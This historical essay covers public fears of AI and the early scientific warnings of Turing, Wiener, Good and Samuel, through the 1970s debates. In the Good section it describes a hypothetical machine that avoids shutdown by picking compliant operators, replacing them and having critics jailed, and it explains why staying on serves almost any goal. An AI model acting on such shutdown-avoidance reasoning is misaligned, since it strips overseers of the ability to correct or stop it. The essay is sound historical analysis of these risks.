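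Nader and colleagues did find that people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were more likely to say that AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who thought the portrayal realistic, 108 (24%) said this, compared with 33 of the 175 (19%) who thought it unrealistic, an odds ratio of about 1.3.

That gap is small and may not be real. The researchers report a p-value of 0.005, meaning that if there were no relationship, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 surveys. But a standard chi-square test on those four numbers alone gives a p-value of about 0.19. The researchers may have also included people who were undecided about realism, who are not counted in the four numbers.

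The people who found on-screen AI realistic were not especially fearful. Their odds of being optimistic about the future of AI were 2.8 times as high as other people's, and their odds of thinking they could feel affection for an AI were four times as high. They were also less likely to expect AI to replace human jobs. They may have been thinking of friendly AIs such as R2-D2 as much as hostile ones such as Skynet.

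When respondents to the same survey chose from a list of images that came to mind when they thought of AI, 527 picked killer robots and 647 picked helpful ones. Only 228 said that AI could take over the world, while 624 said it could replace human jobs. A killer robot need not imply a takeover, so the answers about each are not directly comparable. Still, many people evidently associated AI with killer robots without believing that it could take over the world.

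*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in Britain. Those who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each of eight ideas about it in the media or in conversation, then rated how concerned or excited each idea made them on a scale from 1 to 10. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited |
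|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% |
| Strengthen our military power | 30% | 34% | 17% |
| Lead people to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% |
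| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% |

Cave and colleagues call the third idea "Uprising", but the sentence respondents read does not mention a revolt. It would fit Butler's gradual transfer of power as well as it fits *The Terminator*. The researchers did not ask about fiction separately, so the 44% who had heard the idea may have got it from a newspaper or a friend.

The ideas people had heard before were not consistently the ones that frightened them, which suggests that stories were not the only source of their fears. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, yet 51% were concerned about it. So at least three in ten people were worried by an idea they did not remember hearing before. They may have forgotten hearing it, but it seems likelier that they judged the idea for themselves when the researchers presented it.

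When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 who answered talked about robots, but only 14 respondents brought up fiction. Six of these named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. The researchers thought the number was too small to draw conclusions from, but they suggested that the talk of robots may itself come from films, because films so often give AI a body.

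### Experiments on killer robots

Experiments can avoid the problem of reverse causation because the researchers decide what each participant sees. The best-known example concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding each time. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, who was struck by how much the *Terminator* films influenced debate about these weapons. He wondered whether people would fear them at all if science fiction had not prepared them to.

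In 2013, the American political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested something close to Scharre's question, in an experiment they describe on the political science website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons, and varied whether the wording called them "killer robots". They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their opinion of the weapons, and half answered it afterwards. Going through a list of films first should bring the films to mind, which psychologists call priming.

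Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and answering the film questions first increased opposition further, but only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral and tactical reasons against leaving decisions about killing to machines. Carpenter concluded that campaigners for a ban were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

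The result for devoted viewers is harder to interpret. Reverse causation could explain why they opposed the weapons, but not, by itself, why the order of the questions mattered, since the researchers chose the order. Reminding these viewers of the films apparently affected their answers, perhaps by changing their minds briefly or by bringing forward an objection they already had. According to Pintér, the kind of fiction mattered too, because viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* opposed the weapons more than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

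A priming experiment also tests a much narrower question than the one Scharre asked. It measures how a reminder lasting a few minutes affects people who have lived with these films for years. If *The Terminator* had made nearly everyone a little more afraid in 1984, another reminder in 2013 might well have made no difference.

Other experiments have not closed this gap. James Bingaman and colleagues presented AI to Americans as either social progress or a Pandora's box, using text and images that included some from films. The framing affected support for AI. Pintér takes this as a sign that films could change public acceptance of AI. That goes beyond what the experiment showed, because a text that calls AI a Pandora's box argues against it explicitly, while viewers of *The Matrix* have to work out that argument themselves. In another study, 128 engineering students watched science fiction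 films and read an article, and nearly half then thought a technological takeover was realistic. But the researchers did not report what the students believed beforehand, so the result does not show whether the films changed their views.

Pintér concludes from the research as a whole that the influence of science fiction varies and is not a simple matter of cause and effect. In one American survey, for example, watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Viewers who also followed technology news were more supportive, while those who often talked about technology with other people were less so. Pintér also notes that there are few experiments and no studies that follow the same people over a long period.

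### How far the later results apply before 2000

The people in these later studies knew AI from their phones as well as from films, whereas in 1980 hardly anyone outside a laboratory had used anything called artificial intelligence. Nader and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fiction changes beliefs most when it is people's main source of information on a subject. If so, fiction may have influenced ideas about AI more before 2000 than any recent survey would show.

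There is some evidence that fiction was prominent in newspaper coverage of AI in those years. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found that the association between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. Pintér thinks the success of *Terminator 2* in 1991 was probably the reason. A separate study of nearly forty years of media coverage also found that films were most prominent in the 1990s. However, these findings concern what journalists wrote, which may not reflect what readers feared.

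The surveys from the 1970s are the closest thing to direct evidence, and they do not suggest that films strongly shaped public opinion. Six years after *2001* and four years after *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, nearly three-quarters of La Porte and Metlay's new sample thought that computers had made life better. A large effect on general attitudes to computers would be hard to reconcile with that figure, but a smaller effect, or one limited to the idea of intelligent machines, remains possible.

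La Porte and Metlay conducted one round of interviews before the 1973 energy crisis and another after it. Nobody appears to have interviewed the same people before and after the release of *The Terminator*, and researchers can no longer do so.

### One film that reached the White House

Fiction can affect policy without changing public opinion, if a policymaker sees it. Scholars of international relations often claim that popular culture influences policy, but Carpenter notes in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that they have rarely used observational data to examine this. The best-documented case involving computers is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager dials into a military computer, thinking it belongs to a games company. He starts what he takes to be a game, and the computer prepares to fight a real nuclear war.

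President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, just after it opened. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, after a review by several agencies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. It set national policy for securing telecommunications and computer systems, and gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading part in protecting them.

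The directive is a dated official document, but Vessey's answer is known mainly from later accounts. A connection between the two is plausible, though fifteen months and a good deal of official work separate them. The directive's stated reason is that foreign states, terrorists and criminals could exploit electronic systems, and it does not mention a film. Some such policy might have come anyway, since government specialists had known about the weakness for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had described the risks of shared computers in 1967. The screenwriters of *WarGames* consulted him, so Reagan's question owed something to an expert's warning that had reached him through the film.

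In *WarGames*, an outsider can get into a military computer by telephone, and the computer, once started, can take the country to war by itself. Directive 145 addressed the first danger, hacking, but not machine intelligence. The case is good evidence that a film can make a powerful person ask a question, but not that fiction made the American government afraid of thinking machines.

### Images or fears?

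The evidence that fiction supplied the images is much stronger than the evidence that it created the fear. People recognise killer robots at once, use them as shorthand and often joke about them, and journalists in the 1990s used them when writing about AI. The fears people reported before 2000 were mostly about jobs, records and being treated as a number, and their dealings with employers, credit agencies and government offices had given them reason to worry. In 2013, calling a weapon a killer robot did not make Americans dislike it more.

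Fiction may still have affected some people. Devoted viewers of science fiction answered differently in Young and Carpenter's experiment, and none of these studies would have detected a slow effect that reached almost everyone. Fiction may also have helped turn a vague unease about computers into the specific expectation that they would one day rebel. But Lee's respondents were already describing an awesome thinking machine in 1963, before the films that usually get the blame were made.

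## What did the early scientific papers warn of?

By 1963, when Lee's respondents described an awesome thinking machine, a few scientists had been discussing the dangers of such machines for more than a decade. The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good made arguments that researchers took up again around 2000. All three also mentioned stories, so we can tell which ideas they took from fiction and which were their own.

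### Turing and the machine that surprises its maker

Turing described the general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built one. In 1951 he gave two radio talks on whether such machines could think. The BBC broadcast one of them, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May as the second lecture in a series by computer pioneers, and repeated it in July.

The usual argument against thinking machines came from Ada Lovelace. More than a century earlier, she had written that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed that this described the computers of 1951. A mathematician planned each calculation in advance and preferred to have little doubt about the result. But Turing argued that although a working machine has to follow its orders, the people giving them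 might not know what the results would be. He compared this to planting a seed, which comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination. He expected programming a machine to think to be much like teaching, and thought its makers should be pleased when it surprised them.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing also asked what would become of people if machines thought better than they did. Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought humans would feel humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might also overtake humans one day, but nobody worries about it because their intelligence has hardly changed. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". He refused to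 comfort his listeners by listing things machines would never do.

He was more definite about when a machine could answer typed questions so well that people would find it very hard to tell from a human being. He thought this would probably happen by the end of the century. He did not say how much longer it would take to reach a machine that surpassed everyone.

Turing gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. He expected that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing predicted that intellectuals would oppose the project for fear of losing their jobs. He thought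 they would be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant his prediction that machines would take control. Some treat it as a joke, and others as satire on intellectuals who thought no machine could do their work. The reference to *Erewhon* does not settle the matter, because Butler's novel is also a satire. Turing gave reasons why machines might become cleverer than people, but he relied on Butler for the reason they would then take control instead of continuing to do as they were told.

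His mother recalled that he had been especially fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and thought it had possibly started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. She made this guess after his death, but it is still more direct evidence of a novel's influence on a particular person than any of the public surveys offer.

### Wiener and the machine that does as it is told

Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* printed a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He thought this belief made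 people complacent. They assumed they could always interfere with a machine or change its instructions, so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control.

Wiener's evidence came from game-playing programs, mainly one that IBM had developed for checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of program gives each possible move a score and plays the move with the highest one. Wiener described the scoring in words. In symbols, the score of a move m is

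S(m) = w₁f₁(m) + w₂f₂(m) + … + wₙfₙ(m)

Each f measures something the programmer thinks is important, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and each w is the weight the program gives it. If the weights never change, the program plays rigidly, and an opponent who finds a trick can use it again. A learning program stops from time to time to review its past games. It calculates which weights would best separate the games it won from those it lost or drew, then plays on with the new weights.

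After 10 to 20 hours of play, a program like this was clearly better at checkers than its programmer. It still finished games clumsily, because it used the same strategy when few pieces were left. At chess, learning programs had reached only a fair amateur standard. Wiener nevertheless concluded that such programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

Wiener's wording was strong for a loss at checkers. The programmer could not foresee the program's moves, but he could still switch it off or rewrite it. To argue that such a machine could be dangerous, Wiener also needed to show that people might fail to step in and that the machine might be doing something they did not want.

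Machines might act too quickly for people to step in, just as a driver with good brakes can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly. Wiener thought people could probably understand any machine eventually, but that this might take years or even generations longer than the machine took to act. Learning makes the problem worse, because the designer no longer knows how the machine reaches many of its conclusions.

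Wiener compared people who have a working off switch, but may not know when to use it, to patients with locomotor ataxia. These patients' muscles work, but they fall over because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in. Turing had mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, and Wiener's comparison explains why choosing the moment could be the hard part.

A machine may do something unwanted because its goal leaves out part of what its owner cares about. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory works as programmed, but it makes bottles nobody will buy, and the owner may be bankrupt by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

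His more serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to provide the data would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to train it on a war game with artificial rules for winning. If those rules did not match the country's real aims, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that destroyed the country. The ward robot that leaves pills beside sleeping patients fails in the same way, on a much smaller scale.

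Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The disasters he described require both a wrong goal and a machine that nobody can stop, because an owner who notices a wrong goal in time can limit the harm, and an unstoppable machine with the right goal does little harm.

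The bottle factory is the weaker of his examples, since most owners would look in the warehouse before six months had passed. The war machine is harder to dismiss because its makers could not test its goal against a real war in advance, and they might have no chance to correct it afterwards.

In a separate argument, Wiener compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have controlled their less intelligent masters. He expected machines to do the same as they became more capable, bringing Butler's catastrophe nearer.

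This argument is weaker than the one about goals, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own that he could pursue at his master's expense, while a machine may have no purpose except the one its makers gave it. Part of the paradox remains, however. An intelligent assistant is useful because it uses its own judgement, but its owner makes fewer of the decisions as it does so more.

### Literal-minded magic

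Wiener also used stories about magic, including "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, cannot stop it, and is about to drown when the master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The story therefore illustrates the problem of speed as well as the danger of a badly chosen order.

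W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" is about the goal alone. A man acquires a talisman that grants three wishes, and asks for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the young man, and hands him £200 from the company. The father then wishes for his son to come back, hears a ghost knocking at the door, and uses the last wish to send it away. The story strengthens Wiener's point because the first wish is not unusually careless. Nobody asking for money would think to add that it must not come from the death of a child, yet a complete wish would have to rule out every unacceptable way of granting it.

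The stories illustrate Wiener's argument but are not evidence for it. Jacobs invented the disaster for a horror story, so we can't use it to judge how often real instructions go wrong. Wiener's other examples would support his conclusion just as well without the stories about magic.

One of Wiener's tales also confuses his argument. In this story from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman releases a genie from a sealed vessel and finds that it has vowed to kill him. Wiener offered it as another example of magic that carries out requests literally, but the genie is hostile, and its vow has nothing to do with a badly worded request. A reader who remembered the genie but not the bottle factory could easily think Wiener expected machines to turn against their owners.

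Journalists mixed up the two ideas as well. Burck's (1964) *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* began with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines, all as examples of one ancient fear that human inventions might destroy their makers. But Frankenstein's monster has a grievance against its maker, while the apprentice's broom is only carrying water as it was told to.

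### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program on which Wiener relied, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main points. Samuel argued that a machine "is not a genie". It does not work by magic, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

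Newspapers had given Arthur Samuel some reason to answer this way. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, they presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler. Samuel's reply is a good answer to Butler, whose philosopher in *Erewhon* feared conscious machines. It also answers the genie and, to some extent, the comparison with slaves.

But Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's argument about goals, which does not depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory has no intentions of its own and ruins its owner by carrying out his. Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions come from its programmer is part of Wiener's explanation of how things go wrong.

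Wiener had said this explicitly some years before. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted a 1952 paper in which Wiener held that the dangers of the machine came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from "an independent will". Samuel took this as a sign that Wiener had been calmer in 1952, but did not mention that the passage contradicts the view he had attacked in 1960.

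The claim that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it could mean two things. The first is that the program and its data determine everything the machine does, which nobody in this dispute needed to deny. The second is that the programmer can foresee what the machine will do, and Samuel's own program is a counterexample. He supplied the measures, the aim of winning and the rule for changing the weights, but the weights themselves depended on the games, and the finished program played better than he did. Turing had drawn this distinction nine years earlier, when he said that people can give orders without knowing the consequences.

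Other computer scientists were also losing patience with the slogan. Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that it was a cliché to say a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought the remark had been useful for explaining early computers to beginners, but had begun to "wear thin" now that programs could play draughts and prove theorems. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle, AOB, with its mirror image, BOA. Good thought some of the programs' proofs were better than those the programmers would have found.

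Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. On Samuel's account, if the war machine destroys the country, the people who programmed it are responsible. Wiener wanted to know how they could prevent the disaster, and knowing whom to blame does not help much with that.

Samuel's argument that one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion was also weaker than he thought. Wiener could reject both beliefs, because his bottle factory example depends on neither. Turing had been willing to consider in his BBC talk that the feeling of free will might be an illusion.

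Wiener clarified his position in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, a few weeks before he died. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, which was essentially intellectual laziness. He said people worshipped gadgets and wanted to leave decisions to the machine, which he nicknamed "Tin Mike". If machines ended up cleverer than people, he said, it would be suicide, not assassination. He called talk of thinking robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to Tin Mike.

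Wiener was cautious about what computers could do. He thought they were not learning more than people and would not for a long time, if ever. A checkers program had beaten its inventor, but only until the inventor "learned a little more about checkers". Wiener thought that people used computers intelligently in about 10% of cases, and that in many of the others they used them to buy intelligence that was not there.

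He was as worried about war as before. He said there were no experts in nuclear war because nobody had experienced one, and that any rules for winning it would therefore be artificial. He compared automatic machines to magic, which may give people what they ask for but leaves them to work out what that should be. He wanted systems that would show what happens if someone presses the button in many different circumstances, and above all when not to press it. This was the closest he came in the interview to proposing a technical remedy. Such systems would leave the decision to people, but would not help them if the simulation left out something important.

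In 1981, Samuel described Wiener's concern as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. This is a reasonable judgement on the previous twenty years. But Wiener's warning was conditional, and it is difficult to call it a false alarm when no government is known to have given a learning machine the power to start a nuclear war.

### Good's intelligence explosion

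Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. His best-known argument is about machines that design other machines. The mathematician John von Neumann had considered something similar in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He proposed that simple automata can build only automata simpler than themselves, but that above a certain complexity the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing more complex successors. He was interested in the theory of reproduction and did not present the idea as a warning.

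Good reached the warning gradually. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes a 1959 report in which Good expected that machines able to design better machines would lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

Good was more optimistic in 1962. He suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, since evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby and humans had existed for only a million of them. Getting from the lizard to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, would be a matter of expense. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good recognised that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, so he proposed letting it improve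 itself instead. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, an oracle controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The best-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. According to Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks that he gave in 1962 and 1963 to specialists in biological communication and AI. The argument has these steps:

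1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

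Good also predicted that people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. This prediction and his earlier guess of 1978 were both wrong, but the five steps do not depend on a date.

The third step follows from the first two, since Good defined the machine as better than people at everything intellectual. The fourth follows less easily, because each redesign may add less intelligence than the one before. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's intelligence score. If every later redesign also adds 10, intelligence rises without limit. If each adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but we can't tell from his definition alone which pattern is right.

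In 1962 he had been more careful. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

The proviso in the fifth step turns the argument into a warning, but writers often omit it. Gizmodo points out that they also often omit the paper's opening sentence, where Good says that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought that people needed the machine and needed it to be docile.

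Good did not explain how to make the machine docile. His proviso assumes some of the control that it is meant to provide, because asking the machine how to control it is useful only if people can already trust its answer. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but thought that Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins.

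Immediately after the proviso, Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He credited science fiction writers with noticing the problem of control, but he does not appear to have taken the idea of an intelligence explosion from a story, since he derived it from a definition and his own work on learning machines. Wiener, by contrast, had an argument about control and used old tales to illustrate it.

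### The trouble with the off switch

The *Ithaca Journal*'s 1961 advice to pull out the plug was still popular at the end of the decade. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) returned to the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he explained why being ready to cut off its power might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later have those opponents imprisoned or executed if necessary. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

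In Good's example, each early step looks like ordinary good management, and nobody is forced to accept it. By contrast, the computer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, released the same year, threatens people with missiles. The operators of Good's machine would be able to switch it off, but the machine would have chosen operators with little reason to do so.

Good did not explain why a machine would try to stay on. It may not need a will to survive, which Samuel would have said it lacks. A machine that has stopped cannot make bottles or win wars, so if it can plan at all, staying on is a step towards almost any goal that people give it. In Samuel's terms, this would be a subsidiary intention derived from the programmer's own, so his account of where a machine's intentions come from is compatible with the behaviour that Good feared.

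The harder objection is that Good's machine understands people's careers and fears and can influence politics, which no computer could do in 1970. Good had assumed this ability in his definition of ultraintelligence. His argument shows that an off switch may not control a machine far cleverer than its operators, but not that anyone was close to building one.

Good also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people altogether. The machines' society might be complex, but if they were not conscious it would be pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He valued such a world at zero, above societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, which he gave a negative value.

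### Arguments without a research programme

By 1970 these scientists had argued that programmers may not foresee what a learning machine does, that a machine may pursue a goal its owners did not really want, that machines may improve one another, and that an off switch may fail. Their examples were good enough for other people to examine and dispute, as Samuel did. Fiction usually gave readers less to examine, because a storyteller does not have to say which assumption produces the disaster.

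The only experimental evidence was the checkers program Samuel had built to study learning. It showed that a program could surpass its maker at a game, but it did not test Wiener's more important claim that a machine would pursue a badly chosen goal at the expense of the real one. A modest test looks possible even with the equipment of 1960, though nobody seems to have tried it. Someone could have set a learning program to capture as many pieces as it could, instead of to win, and counted the winnable games it lost.

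There was no method for getting a goal right either. Wiener told people to make sure of the machine's purpose, and ended his paper by asking scientists to use the full strength of their imagination to examine where new techniques might lead. The advice was sensible but gave engineers no procedure to follow. Good's aim of serving human beings has the same difficulty, since someone would have to specify what counts as serving them. In 1974 the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi took up Wiener's slave paradox and applied this objection to Asimov's First Law. He argued that a robot could not reliably avoid harming people without almost infinite knowledge of what is good or bad for them in every situation.

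These papers also did not lead to continuous work. Turing had died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, and Samuel thought there was no problem to work on. Control was only a small part of even Good's most famous paper. It discusses ultraintelligent machines and their value in about four of its roughly fifty pages, and most of the rest is about meaning, memory and the brain. Its abstract presents a theory of how groups of brain cells might store meaning and make recall possible, which Good thought a designer would need.

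In 1970 Good wrote that someone should start an association to discuss the ultraintelligent machine. He argued that its effects would be so enormous that even a small chance of its early arrival justified the discussion. He hoped that by 1980 people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and the safeguards, but no such association seems to have followed. In 1982 Good noted that philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, and suggested that it might be necessary to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it about ethics.

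## Why did organised work begin around 2000 and not earlier?

The closest response to Good's 1970 appeal for an association was a meeting in June 1972, when ten men spent five days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como discussing the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who directed AI research at Edinburgh and had known Good since they worked as codebreakers, organised it with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. He put Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine on the reading list. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructed the discussions from archives.

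The group drew up a long list of dangers. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. AI might help "political megalomaniacs", give governments better ways to watch and coerce people, and lead to "international cut-throat competition". Michie handed out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, asking when machines would match adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of a takeover.

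The group had a sponsor for its 1972 meeting but agreed on hardly any action. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said it was "too early to speculate", and planned to tell the meeting that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies. They all signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Michie later asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold a second conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he could not find the money or the participants.

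### Weizenbaum and the tasks computers should not have

The best-known critic of AI in that decade was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its most famous version, imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for a key word in each sentence, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it could produce a question about how long they had been unhappy, though it had no information about what unhappiness is.

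*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists the reactions to ELIZA that shocked him: people wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. Weizenbaum saw from ELIZA that a program could win people's trust without understanding anything they told it.

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers could perform them. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum quoted his own statement that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach. But he thought that any intelligence depends on what it has learned from experience, and that a computer's experience would always differ from a person's, so its intelligence would remain "alien" in some human affairs,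 however powerful it became.

He applied this to psychotherapy. Surgeons have to treat a patient as an object while operating, but they should remember that the patient is a whole person, and nobody should encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects. Weizenbaum feared that a computer therapist would do this. He answered the argument that it might cure people by saying that a lobotomy, in which surgeons cut connections in the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders.

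In the book, Weizenbaum more broadly criticised what he called instrumental reason, which is reasoning only about how to reach a goal. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises one of his examples. Some American scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam, but instead of opposing it on moral grounds, they proposed laying landmines over wide areas as an alternative.

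McCarthy, by then at Stanford, answered in a draft review, and the two men exchanged replies in April 1976. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) rejected the argument from experience. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind have very different experiences from everyone else, yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. This shows that understanding can survive the loss of two senses, but deafblind people still have human bodies and usually grow up in human families, and a computer would have neither.

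McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less about computer therapy than their tone suggests. McCarthy thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature and said he would not support any existing candidate. But he did not consider the idea immoral in itself, provided that researchers tested for benefits and side effects as they would with any other treatment. He thought a lobotomy that destroyed someone's personality was not a cure, so a proper test would already count the damage that worried Weizenbaum.

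That answers the point about patients. But Weizenbaum also believed that machine therapy would damage how a whole culture thought about human beings, and a trial that measured patients' symptoms would miss this. He gave little evidence for this belief. McCarthy also raised a good practical question about how a poor graduate student could tell in advance whether research was "obscene", as Weizenbaum had called some of it. Weizenbaum had offered examples but no rule that a student could apply.

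McCarthy also worried that Weizenbaum's book would be useful to people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work. An earlier draft of his review said the book used computers to support the social critics Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, who, he said, thought the scientific view of the world was morally wrong. Weizenbaum was furious at being linked with the "new left" and called it argument by irrelevant political association.

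### Was he alone?

Powell disputes the view, common in histories of AI, that Weizenbaum was a lone dissenter attacked by a united profession. Four years before his book came out, the researchers at the Villa Serbelloni had shared his fear of programs that nobody could understand and his concern about what machines would do to people's self-image. Michie had even circulated one of Weizenbaum's papers. Powell also corrects the historian Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend the meeting.

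Some of Weizenbaum's colleagues saw merit in his book in 1976. Ben Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, told McCarthy that a few people at MIT had held a short seminar with Weizenbaum. Kuipers then wrote up the book's good points, though he found its accusations shrill. At Stanford, Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from the challenge "to sharpen our moral criteria". Zachary Loeb, a historian who studied Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford, places Weizenbaum in a "community of criticism" that extended beyond computing, but adds that Weizenbaum found the role of critic lonely.

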